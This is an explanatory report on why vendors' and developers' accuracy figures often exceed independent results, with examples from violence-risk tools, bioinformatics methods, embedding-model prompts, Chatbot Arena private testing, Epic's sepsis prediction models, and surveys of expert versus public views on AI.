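Suppose each of the ten variants has a true accuracy of 70%, and the developer tests each on 500 questions. A variant won't get exactly 350 right, because luck affects which questions come up. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance error, is

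√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. A single variant has only about an 8% chance of scoring 73% or more. If the ten variants' errors are independent, the chance that none of them gets there is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. So more often than not, at least one variant reaches 73% by luck.

The average works out much the same. Chance errors of this kind follow a bell curve, and the largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the middle. The best of the ten variants therefore scores about

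70 + 1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 73.2%.

A developer who advertises 73% is quoting a genuine result, but the winning variant will average only 70% on new questions. The effect grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks with the size of the test:

| Variants tried | Average best score, 500 questions | Average best score, 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 70.8% |
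| 10 | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 71.6% |

These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent, as if each variant had its own 500 questions. Developers normally give all their variants the same test, which makes the effect smaller. If the questions happen to be easy, all ten variants score higher, which doesn't help any one of them win. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, a share ρ of the error variance is common to all ten, and selection adds about 1.54 × 2.05 × √(1 − ρ) points. At a correlation of 0.75, the gain falls by half, to 1.6 points. If the variants answer every question identically, the gain is zero. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so 3 points is probably too high for a typical case with a test of this size.

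An easy test still makes every score too high, but a test is about as likely to be too hard as too easy, so this error doesn't consistently favour the developer.

*Over-optimism in bioinformatics* (2010) points out that researchers make the same mistake when they develop an algorithm by choosing among many variants and then compare it with existing methods on the same dataset. They can avoid this by choosing the variant on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. This leaves less data for each step, and the reported score will usually be lower.

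### Designers' studies of their own tools

Prisons and psychiatric hospitals use standard tools to assess whether someone is likely to become violent. Some tools add up points for known risk factors, while others guide a clinician's judgment. They are much simpler than modern AI systems, but like many of them, they turn information about a person into a prediction that other people act on. The tools' designers can earn money from manuals, training and expert testimony, and they often publish studies of how well their own tools work.

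In 2013, researchers combined studies of nine widely used tools for predicting who will offend. The studies covered 30,165 people in 104 samples, and about 31% of them offended over an average of four and a half years. The researchers measured accuracy with the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. A ratio of 1 means that the tool does no better than chance. The ratio was 6.22 (95% confidence interval 4.68 to 8.26) in studies that a designer of the tool co-wrote and 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) in independent studies, a difference known as an *authorship effect*.

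Doubling the ratio doesn't double a tool's accuracy. Suppose a tool flags 75% of the people who later offend. With a ratio of 6.22, it would also wrongly flag about 33% of those who don't. With a ratio of 3.08, that share would be about 49%, a considerable difference for a prisoner hoping for release.

The evidence is weaker than those two ratios make it look. Only 12 of the 104 samples came from designers' studies, while 92 came from independent ones, and ten samples lacked the data needed for the main comparison. The tools generally sort people into low, moderate and high risk, and the main analysis counted people rated moderate or high as flagged. When the researchers counted only those rated high, they found no clear effect of authorship. When they adjusted for type of offence and each sample's age and ethnic makeup, the estimated effect didn't shrink, but it became less certain (p =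 0.08).

The researchers also found the effect only in journal articles, not in theses, government reports or conference papers, which might mean that designers don't publish studies in which their tools do badly. But this comparison is close to worthless, because only two of the designers' samples came from outside journals, and those two gave an even higher ratio of 8.73.

Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether the effect exists. A review of three of the tools found an average correlation between prediction and outcome of 0.37 in designers' studies and 0.28 in other studies. The designers of two of those tools then reviewed the research again, adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples, and concluded that designers and independent researchers got similar results. A master's thesis supervised by designers of some of the other tools also found no effect.

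Designers were therefore behind both reviews that found no difference, which is awkward but doesn't make the reviews wrong. Adding unpublished studies and removing overlaps were sensible corrections. The reviews were weaker statistically, because the designers reported no significance test and the thesis relied on overlapping confidence intervals, which can occur even when a difference is significant.

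Designers may also get better results because they use their tools properly. They know the manual, they train the people who fill in the forms, and they may study the kind of person they built the tool for. The 2013 analysis found no sign that training explained the gap, but only about a third of the samples had any report of training. Of the 83 studies, 25 had a designer or translator of the tool as an author. None of those 25 disclosed this in a conflict of interest statement, so readers would have had trouble noticing it.

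### New methods in other people's papers

Buchka and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in programs that clean up raw data from a laboratory chip measuring chemical marks on DNA. Biologists can choose from dozens of these programs, and most papers that introduce a new one compare it with older ones.

To find neutral tests, the researchers used papers written for another purpose. Suppose one team publishes method A, a second team later publishes method B and shows that it beats A, and a third team then publishes method C and compares it with both. The third team wants C to win but has no particular reason to care whether A or B comes second, so its paper contains a fairly neutral comparison of A and B.

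In the papers that introduced them, the new methods beat older ones in 18 of 19 comparisons (95%). In later neutral papers, the same methods won 49.5 of 77 comparisons (64.3%), counting a tie as half a win. A new method that was no better than an old one would win about half the time, so the new methods were better on average, but much less reliably than their creators' papers suggested. When the researchers counted each separate test within a paper, the new methods won 83% of the time in their creators' papers and 61% in the neutral ones. The creators' papers therefore reported some losses on individual tests, even though their method nearly always won overall.

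Part of this gap would exist even if every researcher were neutral. A method that loses to its predecessor is unlikely to get a paper, so the published methods include some that won by luck and will do worse when tested again. This is the best-of-ten effect again, except that reviewers and editors also help pick the winner. AI companies presumably select in a similar way when they decide which models to release.

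Buchka and colleagues present their survey as an illustration, and they didn't search the literature systematically. The person who recorded the results knew which papers were neutral and expected them to be less favourable. Narrow and large wins counted the same, so the percentages measure how often the new methods won but not how much worse they performed. Because the same methods appear in many comparisons, the researchers couldn't calculate meaningful confidence intervals.

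### Bias, skill or the wrong test?

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) investigated why new methods do worse in later studies. They took two pairs of methods, each pair designed for the same task. They reproduced the study that introduced each method, then tested the other method in the pair using that study's data, competing methods and performance measures. The first pair, PINSPlus and NEMO, sort cancer patients into groups with different forms of the disease. The second pair, SFMEB and MBCdeg, identify genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another.

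| Method | In its own authors' study | In the other method's study |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | clearly the best of four | among the three worst of eight at finding groups with different survival |
| NEMO | best or close to it on every measure | still the best |
| SFMEB | best in 13 of 15 settings | worse than every competitor in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | good in most settings, very poor in some | worse than every competitor in 10 of 15 settings |

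Three of the four did worse on the other method's test, mainly because of the data. PINSPlus did worse even though both teams had used the same public archive of cancer data. The PINSPlus study had included all ten cancer types in the NEMO study, and PINSPlus had found groups with significantly different survival in nine of them. But the two teams had prepared the data differently. For example, they had handled missing values in different ways, and NEMO's team had kept fewer of the measurements. Those choices seem to account for most of the drop. A hospital that stores its records a little differently from the developer's test hospital could see a similar drop.

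The experiment contains some evidence against deliberate bias. SFMEB's developers miscalculated accuracy because of an unhelpful default in a software package, and the error made some competing methods look better than they were. When Nießl and colleagues corrected it, SFMEB's lead in its own study grew. A team looking hard for every advantage would probably have found the error.

There is also slight evidence of the milder kind of bias, in which researchers gradually adapt their method and their test to each other. NEMO was the method that held up, and its developers had evaluated it with a design they had already used for a general comparison of older methods, so they couldn't easily have shaped the test around NEMO. With only four methods, this could be a coincidence.

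Skill is harder to rule out. Nießl and colleagues hadn't built the methods they were testing and mostly kept the original settings, but the inventors might have chosen better ones for the new data. Some of the tests may also have been unfair. SFMEB's main selling point is that it doesn't need a data-correction step that can easily go wrong, but the other study's data was a poor test of this. MBCdeg was tested on data that included genes completely inactive in one group, and its inventors had never explained how to set it up for such genes. Christina Sauer, who carried out the experiment under the name Nießl, raises the same concerns about the neutral comparisons in her doctoral thesis, *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (2025). She writes that the gap Buchka and colleagues found may come from optimism, from less expert users or from tests that don't match a method's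 purpose.

Whatever causes the drop, a hospital will run the program on its own records with its own staff, so a test by competent outsiders usually predicts the hospital's results better than a test by the developer. Hospitals learned this with prediction models from the records company Epic. The exception is a hospital that gets the developer's engineers along with the software. For that hospital, an independent test could be too pessimistic if the testers set the program up badly.

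### Choosing the prompt

Developers of language models also choose the wording of the instruction, or *prompt*. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) measured how much the wording matters for embedding models. These models turn text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and search engines use them to find relevant documents. The public leaderboard MTEB ranks them using one prompt per task, which comes either with the task or from the model's contributor.

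Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had three language models write about 40 sensible prompts for each of 11 tasks, then ran six embedding models with every prompt. For most of the embedding models, published scores tended to be above the median for these prompts. A developer who tries a few prompts and reports the one that worked is choosing the best of several variants, though the researchers stress that this needn't be deliberate.

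Some published scores were too low, however, and a few were far below what almost any other prompt achieved. The lowest scores belonged mainly to the BGE family of models. Their default prompt asked for a representation of a sentence "for searching relevant passages", and the leaderboard used it for every task, including classifying tweets as happy or sad. Nobody had optimised these scores. If developers always overrated their products, we would not expect to see scores that a user could beat with five minutes' effort.

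The researchers also tested whether a developer could use prompts to climb the leaderboard. When one BGE model used its best prompts and its rivals kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. But when they repeated the calculation with random selections of tasks and prompts, the model's average rank improved only from 4.05 to 3.90. They could put any of the six models at or near the top only by giving it the best prompts and all the others the worst, which no single developer can do on a public leaderboard.

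The study covered small, non-chatbot models and English text. The median prompt may also be too strict a standard, because a serious user will probably try several prompts too and could gain up to 10 percentage points by doing so. A score from a good prompt may be about right for that user, but someone who types the first instruction that comes to mind should expect a lower score.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

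Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with an 11-point lead should win a little under 52%. In 2025 the site was probably the best-known ranking of chatbots, and companies advertised their positions on it. It looks like a good independent test because members of the public ask the questions and cast the votes.

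But companies could choose which entries the public saw. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers had tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from universities.

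As an experiment, Cohere, the AI company where several of the researchers work, entered the same model on the site twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but a developer with many entries can benefit from this noise by publishing the highest-scoring entry and withdrawing the rest.

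The two sides differed most over the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage but about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena put it at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The best of 50 identical entries would score on average 2.25 standard errors above the middle, or about 14 points. Arena also keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so this part of the advantage fades.

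The larger figures came from a different assumption. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply supporting Arena's position, objects that the simulation mixed chance with real differences between variants. It argues that if some variants really are better, helping a company find the best one is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Arena is right that testing several variants helps a developer find a better one, and Singh and colleagues are right that it inflates the reported score. If the true accuracies of the ten variants also vary, with a standard deviation of about 2 points around 70%, the best score will average about 74.5%, and the variant that gets it will have a true accuracy of about 72.2%. The developer has then found a variant about 2 points better than average, but its score overstates its accuracy by about 2 points.

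Private testing may also help a developer by giving it more of the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained a model with and without data from the site and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the style of the leaderboard. When 70% of the training data came from the site, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that another language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection to the exact figure, but training on visitors' questions would very likely still help a model win their votes.

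Both sides had a stake in this argument, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena was defending its own product. Arena did accept some of the criticism. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

The launch of Llama 4 also produced a score that the released product couldn't match. In early April 2025, Meta's model Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press article about the dispute, users were confused because it didn't seem better to them than lower-ranked models. The likely reason is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which users couldn't get. When the site tested the released version, it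 came in 32nd. The original votes were genuine, but they were for a version tuned to win the kind of conversations that voters were judging. Neither luck nor choosing the best of 27 equally good variants can explain a fall of 30 places.

### How often does anyone else test?

The documents that announce AI models seldom include independent test results. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. Only 8 included any evaluation by a third party.

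Comparisons with rivals in these reports were often unreliable too. In 8 reports, the developer had rerun the competing models under the same conditions as its own. In 22, it had copied at least some of the rivals' scores from other documents, where the prompts and scoring rules may have differed. Only 4 reports mentioned training a model more than once or gave the spread of results between training runs, and all 4 dated from before 2024. The omission is understandable because training a large model repeatedly is extremely expensive, but without that information readers can't tell a small improvement from luck.

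Two AI models read and coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A script checked that the quoted passages were real, but no human has checked whether the models interpreted them correctly. The sample also left out models without a published paper, which are probably the worst documented. But outsiders can test an open-weight model as soon as it is released, so a model with no independent score in its launch report may have received one later.

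Outsiders do most of the testing on some subjects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 248 sources published after release, most of them by third parties, on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance between groups of people more broadly and more rigorously than developers did, and developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped sell the product or met a legal requirement. This is evidence about what developers choose to measure, and it doesn't show that the scores they publish are too high.

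For current AI models, then, there is no good equivalent of the 6.22 and 3.08 for violence prediction. To get one, researchers would need to pair a large number of developers' scores with independent scores for the same model version on the same test, using the same prompts and computing time. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way of recording who reported each score, including a mark for scores that only the developer has reported. This would make such pairs much easier to find. Outsiders would still depend on developers for access to models they can't download.

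## What did hospitals find when they checked a vendor's accuracy figures?

Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds more than 325 million patients' records, gives its customers accuracy figures for its prediction models. Researchers at some of the hospitals that use Epic have compared these figures with results from their own patients. Epic trains the models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to its other customers. One model estimates which patients are about to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and another estimates which will be back in hospital within 30 days.

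### What the figures measure

Epic usually reports the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who later develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Researchers at the University of Michigan measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, which flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* wrongly reported the AUROC as the share of patients the model gets right, saying that it identifies people at risk "just 63 percent of the time".

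A nurse responding to alerts will care more about the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on how common the condition is and on the threshold, the score at which the hospital sets the software to raise an alert.

### Epic's figures and everyone else's

Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, have combined the outside checks. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, found 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients, and averaged the AUROCs for each model that at least two studies had tested:

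| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside studies | Lowest and highest outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (2018 model) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 and 0.65 |
| Death within the next year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 and 0.82 |
| Return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 and 0.76 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 and 0.85 |

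For a sixth model, which predicts deaths in intensive care, Epic reported 0.90 and the only outside study found 0.89.

All six outside results were lower than Epic's. If each had been equally likely to come out higher or lower, all six would be lower one time in 64, so the direction probably isn't due to chance. But the size of the gap varies widely. For deterioration and intensive care deaths it is 0.01, too small for a hospital to notice, and a company that routinely inflated its figures would presumably have inflated those too.

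Two of the averages understate the accuracy of Epic's models. The model that predicts return to hospital scored between 0.72 and 0.76 on general patients at three Duke University hospitals, about what Epic reported. Its average is lower partly because it includes unusual groups, such as 467 people taking intravenous antibiotics at home, for whom the model did no better than chance.

The average for the end-of-life model rests on three studies, two of which covered only cancer patients. Because the results differed so much, the averaging method gave those two small studies nearly as much weight as the third, which covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over. In that large study the AUROC was 0.82, so the gap was 0.07 instead of 0.13. Some of that smaller gap could also be due to age. If Epic's own test included young adults, its AUROC would be higher partly because it is easy to rank 90-year-olds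 above 30-year-olds.

### Why the 2018 sepsis model scored so differently

The best-known check came from the University of Michigan's hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. At the hospital's threshold, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were right.

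Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model, and had chosen a low threshold suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. The threshold does affect the number of false alarms, although Michigan's was within Epic's recommended range. But it can't explain an AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold would also have increased the share of cases missed, which was already 67%.

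Epic pointed out that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors hadn't treated promptly with antibiotics. The researchers had cited the same 183 patients as a weakness because they were only 7% of the sepsis cases. Both readings are reasonable, since finding 183 such patients in under a year at one hospital could save lives, but staff would have had to handle 38 alerts for each of them.

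In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the university's health policy institute, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Michigan's researchers used a definition closer to those of US health agencies. In Singh's view, Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

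A sepsis model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares one set of scores from Epic's newer sepsis model, covering 198,494 hospital visits, with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The paper also cites Cull and colleagues, who tested the 2018 model using diagnosis codes to identify sepsis, much as Epic had, and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

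The model's use of antibiotic orders caused a related problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order tells the doctor little. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at Michigan. They scored the same model on the same patients three times, each time ignoring more of the later predictions:

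| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors were treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Because 4.9% of all the patients developed sepsis, an alert that was right 5% of the time was no better than picking a patient at random. Epic's customers could have correctly calculated an AUROC of either 0.87 or 0.47 in the same hospital.

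Part of the final drop comes from having less information about a patient early in a stay, rather than from the model's reliance on doctors' orders. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored those orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the shortage of early data may account for more than half of the Epic model's drop.

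*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with the timing of alerts across 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers suspected that their patients, who were mostly Hispanic or Black and relatively poor, differed from the patients Epic had used to develop the model.

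Epic's data covered 405,000 hospital visits, but they came from only three healthcare organisations. Even within one network of nine hospitals, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Data from three organisations can't show much of that variation. Still, having few sites should make a figure unreliable in both directions, and biases it upward only if the developer has also fitted the model to those sites.

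The definition and timing of sepsis therefore seem the most likely main causes. Changing which predictions counted moved the AUROC by 0.25 at Michigan, more than the whole gap between Epic's figures and the outside average. Rescoring Epic's three original sites with Michigan's definition would test this directly, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

The average of 0.65 may also understate the model's accuracy at a typical hospital. Nine of the 11 results behind it came from that one network, and the other two came from Michigan and covered many of the same patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) later reported AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 for the 2018 model at four health systems.

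Epic's spokesperson told TechTarget in 2021 that the model was meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and that it could identify some of them up to four hours before clinicians did. An AUROC calculated from the moment when clinicians acted doesn't measure how well the model does this. A hospital that bought the model for early warnings and took 0.76 to 0.83 as a measure of how well it gave them would have overrated it. This doesn't mean that Epic's staff knew their figure was misleading.

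### The 2022 model

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, from company documents, that Epic now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Epic had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. The new model combines the results of many small decision trees, whereas the old one added up weighted risk factors.

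In February 2025, Epic told researchers that the new model's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues then analysed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model on their own past patients. They compared the systems at whatever threshold would flag 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUROC | Patients who developed sepsis | Threshold score | Alerts that were right |
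|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

Only Michigan's result fell below Epic's range, and only by 0.01. The results at Emory and MetroHealth were better than Epic had said. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.84 to 0.88 in Epic's documents. Those documents also said 14% to 20% of alerts would be correct at a threshold that flags 60% of cases, so Epic had told its customers to expect at least four false alerts in every five. The researchers found that 20% were correct, which was within Epic's range.

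Doctors could see the alerts at the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied, which may have inflated the measured accuracy. A doctor who sees an alert may order blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, so an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as having it. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. Doctors at Mass General Brigham couldn't see the scores, so it couldn't have happened there.

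Tuning may not be the main reason for the improvement. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the 2022 model without tuning at three hospitals near Boston and still got 0.86. They used the definition of sepsis that Epic had used to develop the model. That fits with the idea that much of the earlier gap came from a mismatch in definitions, although one hospital group isn't much evidence. The 2022 model is also better than the 2018 model, which it beat on the same patients at all four of Wong and colleagues' health systems.

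It also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. At Mass General Brigham, under the definition Epic had trained the model on, the AUROC didn't fall when researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. But it fell to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis.

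### Why a good AUROC can disappoint

Michigan's results with the new model show how most alerts can be wrong even when the AUROC of 0.82 is accurate. Of every 1,000 patients, 41 developed sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged 60% of them (its *sensitivity*), or about 25 patients. It correctly raised no alert for 83% of the 959 patients without sepsis (its *specificity*), and the other 17%, or 163 patients, got a false alarm. Of the 188 patients with alerts, only about 13% developed sepsis.

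The false alarms outnumber the correct alerts because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 23 to 1. Because the share of correct alerts depends on how common sepsis is, a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee more trustworthy alerts. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than Oregon but a smaller share of correct alerts, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

Whether 13% is good enough depends on what staff do about an alert. If a nurse takes five minutes to check each flagged patient, finding one real case takes just under 40 minutes, which seems reasonable for a condition that kills so many people. But if staff give antibiotics to everyone flagged, or start ignoring the alerts because most are false, the model could do more harm than good.

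The 60% is also somewhat high because it excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient hasn't yet had a basic blood count, because those scores are unreliable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model gave usable warning of about 42% of cases.

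The new model produces a score every 15 minutes, so researchers also have to decide whether to judge it once per stay or once per prediction. Judging it per stay usually means taking each patient's highest score. Tuttle and colleagues explain that this overstates the model's accuracy because patients without sepsis mostly go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm, and because false alarms long before the onset of sepsis don't count against it. When they judged each prediction separately, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one. Other hospitals found smaller drops. Wong and colleagues judged predictions on whether sepsis followed within 12 hours and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 at four health systems.

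### What the hospitals could have done

Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the Michigan study lacked the "validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment". It gave a similar answer to the 2026 review. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson correctly noted that most of the studies concerned older models and said that Epic already advises customers to check models locally.

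Many hospitals evidently hadn't checked the vendor's figures. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. Epic says its customers could see the sepsis model's full formula and accuracy figures, so they had some means of questioning it. But a hospital can't tell from a formula how well the model will work on its own wards, and a developer that knows its customers rarely run tests shouldn't rely on them to correct its figures.

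A hospital can check a model fairly simply by running it silently, with scores hidden from clinicians, and later comparing the scores with patients' outcomes. Mass General Brigham did this for almost six months before considering whether to use the 2022 model. Patel and colleagues recommend silent running as the minimum for any hospital. It would also help a hospital choose a threshold, since a score of 14 flagged 60% of the cases at Michigan but the equivalent score at Emory was 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

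Tuning is harder for a small hospital. Epic recommends using data from at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. A hospital with 10,000 visits a year would need three and a half years to collect that much. That may be one reason more than 100 organisations were still using the 2018 model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and about three years after Epic released the replacement. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had adopted the replacement.

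Some hospitals still using the old model probably overrate it, but others may know its weaknesses and find it useful anyway. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, Epic's director of nursing said MetroHealth had used the model to get antibiotics to emergency patients with sepsis almost an hour sooner. A hospital with a good plan for responding to alerts might benefit from a mediocre model.

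The hospitals that published checks of the 2018 model got a more accurate view of it than Epic's figures gave, but they did so by measuring its performance. There is no sign that hospitals were more sceptical than Epic before anyone had tested the model. Michigan's own operations committee had chosen the alert threshold, and the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute publicised the 2021 results under the headline *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. A headline is weak evidence of what doctors believed, and nobody seems to have asked them to estimate the model's accuracy before the test.

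## Are AI developers more confident than the public, and have their predictions held up?

In polls about what to expect from AI as a whole, AI specialists are consistently more optimistic than the general public. Specialists' predictions have erred in both directions. Company leaders promised self-driving cars years too early, but most AI researchers underestimated how quickly language models would improve.

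### Hopes for society

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. It found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The experts were also much more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (76% against 24%), which is reasonable given the demand for their skills.

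Pew's experts weren't all developers. The researchers drew them from authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which covered business, policy and ethics as well as research. Among the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company staff may know about precautions that academics can't see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

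Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found much gloomier practitioners. Only 33% of them viewed AI's long-term effect on society favourably, compared with 10% of the public, and about half of the practitioners expected the effect to be negative. But this was a convenience sample of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe, recruited in 2025 through university email lists, social media and a survey-swapping site. The 33% is about 25 people, and academics outnumbered industry staff two to one among the practitioners who replied.

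The practitioners Loakman and Lin surveyed were 23 points more positive than the public in the same survey but 23 points less positive than Pew's experts. Who counts as a specialist, along with the survey's country, date and wording, can therefore affect the results as much as being a specialist does.

A German study asked about specific developments. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, gave 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public a list of 71 possibilities, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of them for how likely they were within ten years, how risky, how useful, and how good or bad overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100:

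| Average rating | Academic experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Good or bad overall | −4 | −20 |

The experts were more positive than the public on every measure, although their overall verdict was close to neutral. In a statistical model of the answers, perceived benefit influenced the experts' overall verdicts about three times as much as perceived risk did, but influenced the public's only about twice as much. Better information about reliability wouldn't remove this difference in weighting, because two people who agree that a program gets 4% of discharge letters wrong could still disagree about whether a hospital should use it.

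Nobody can say yet whether experts or the public gave more accurate likelihood ratings. Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the researchers collected the ratings in early 2023, so the ten-year period they cover won't end until 2033. The ratings are quick reactions to one-line scenarios. Only 57 of the 119 experts called themselves an expert or a recognised authority, while the others said they were well informed or had basic knowledge.

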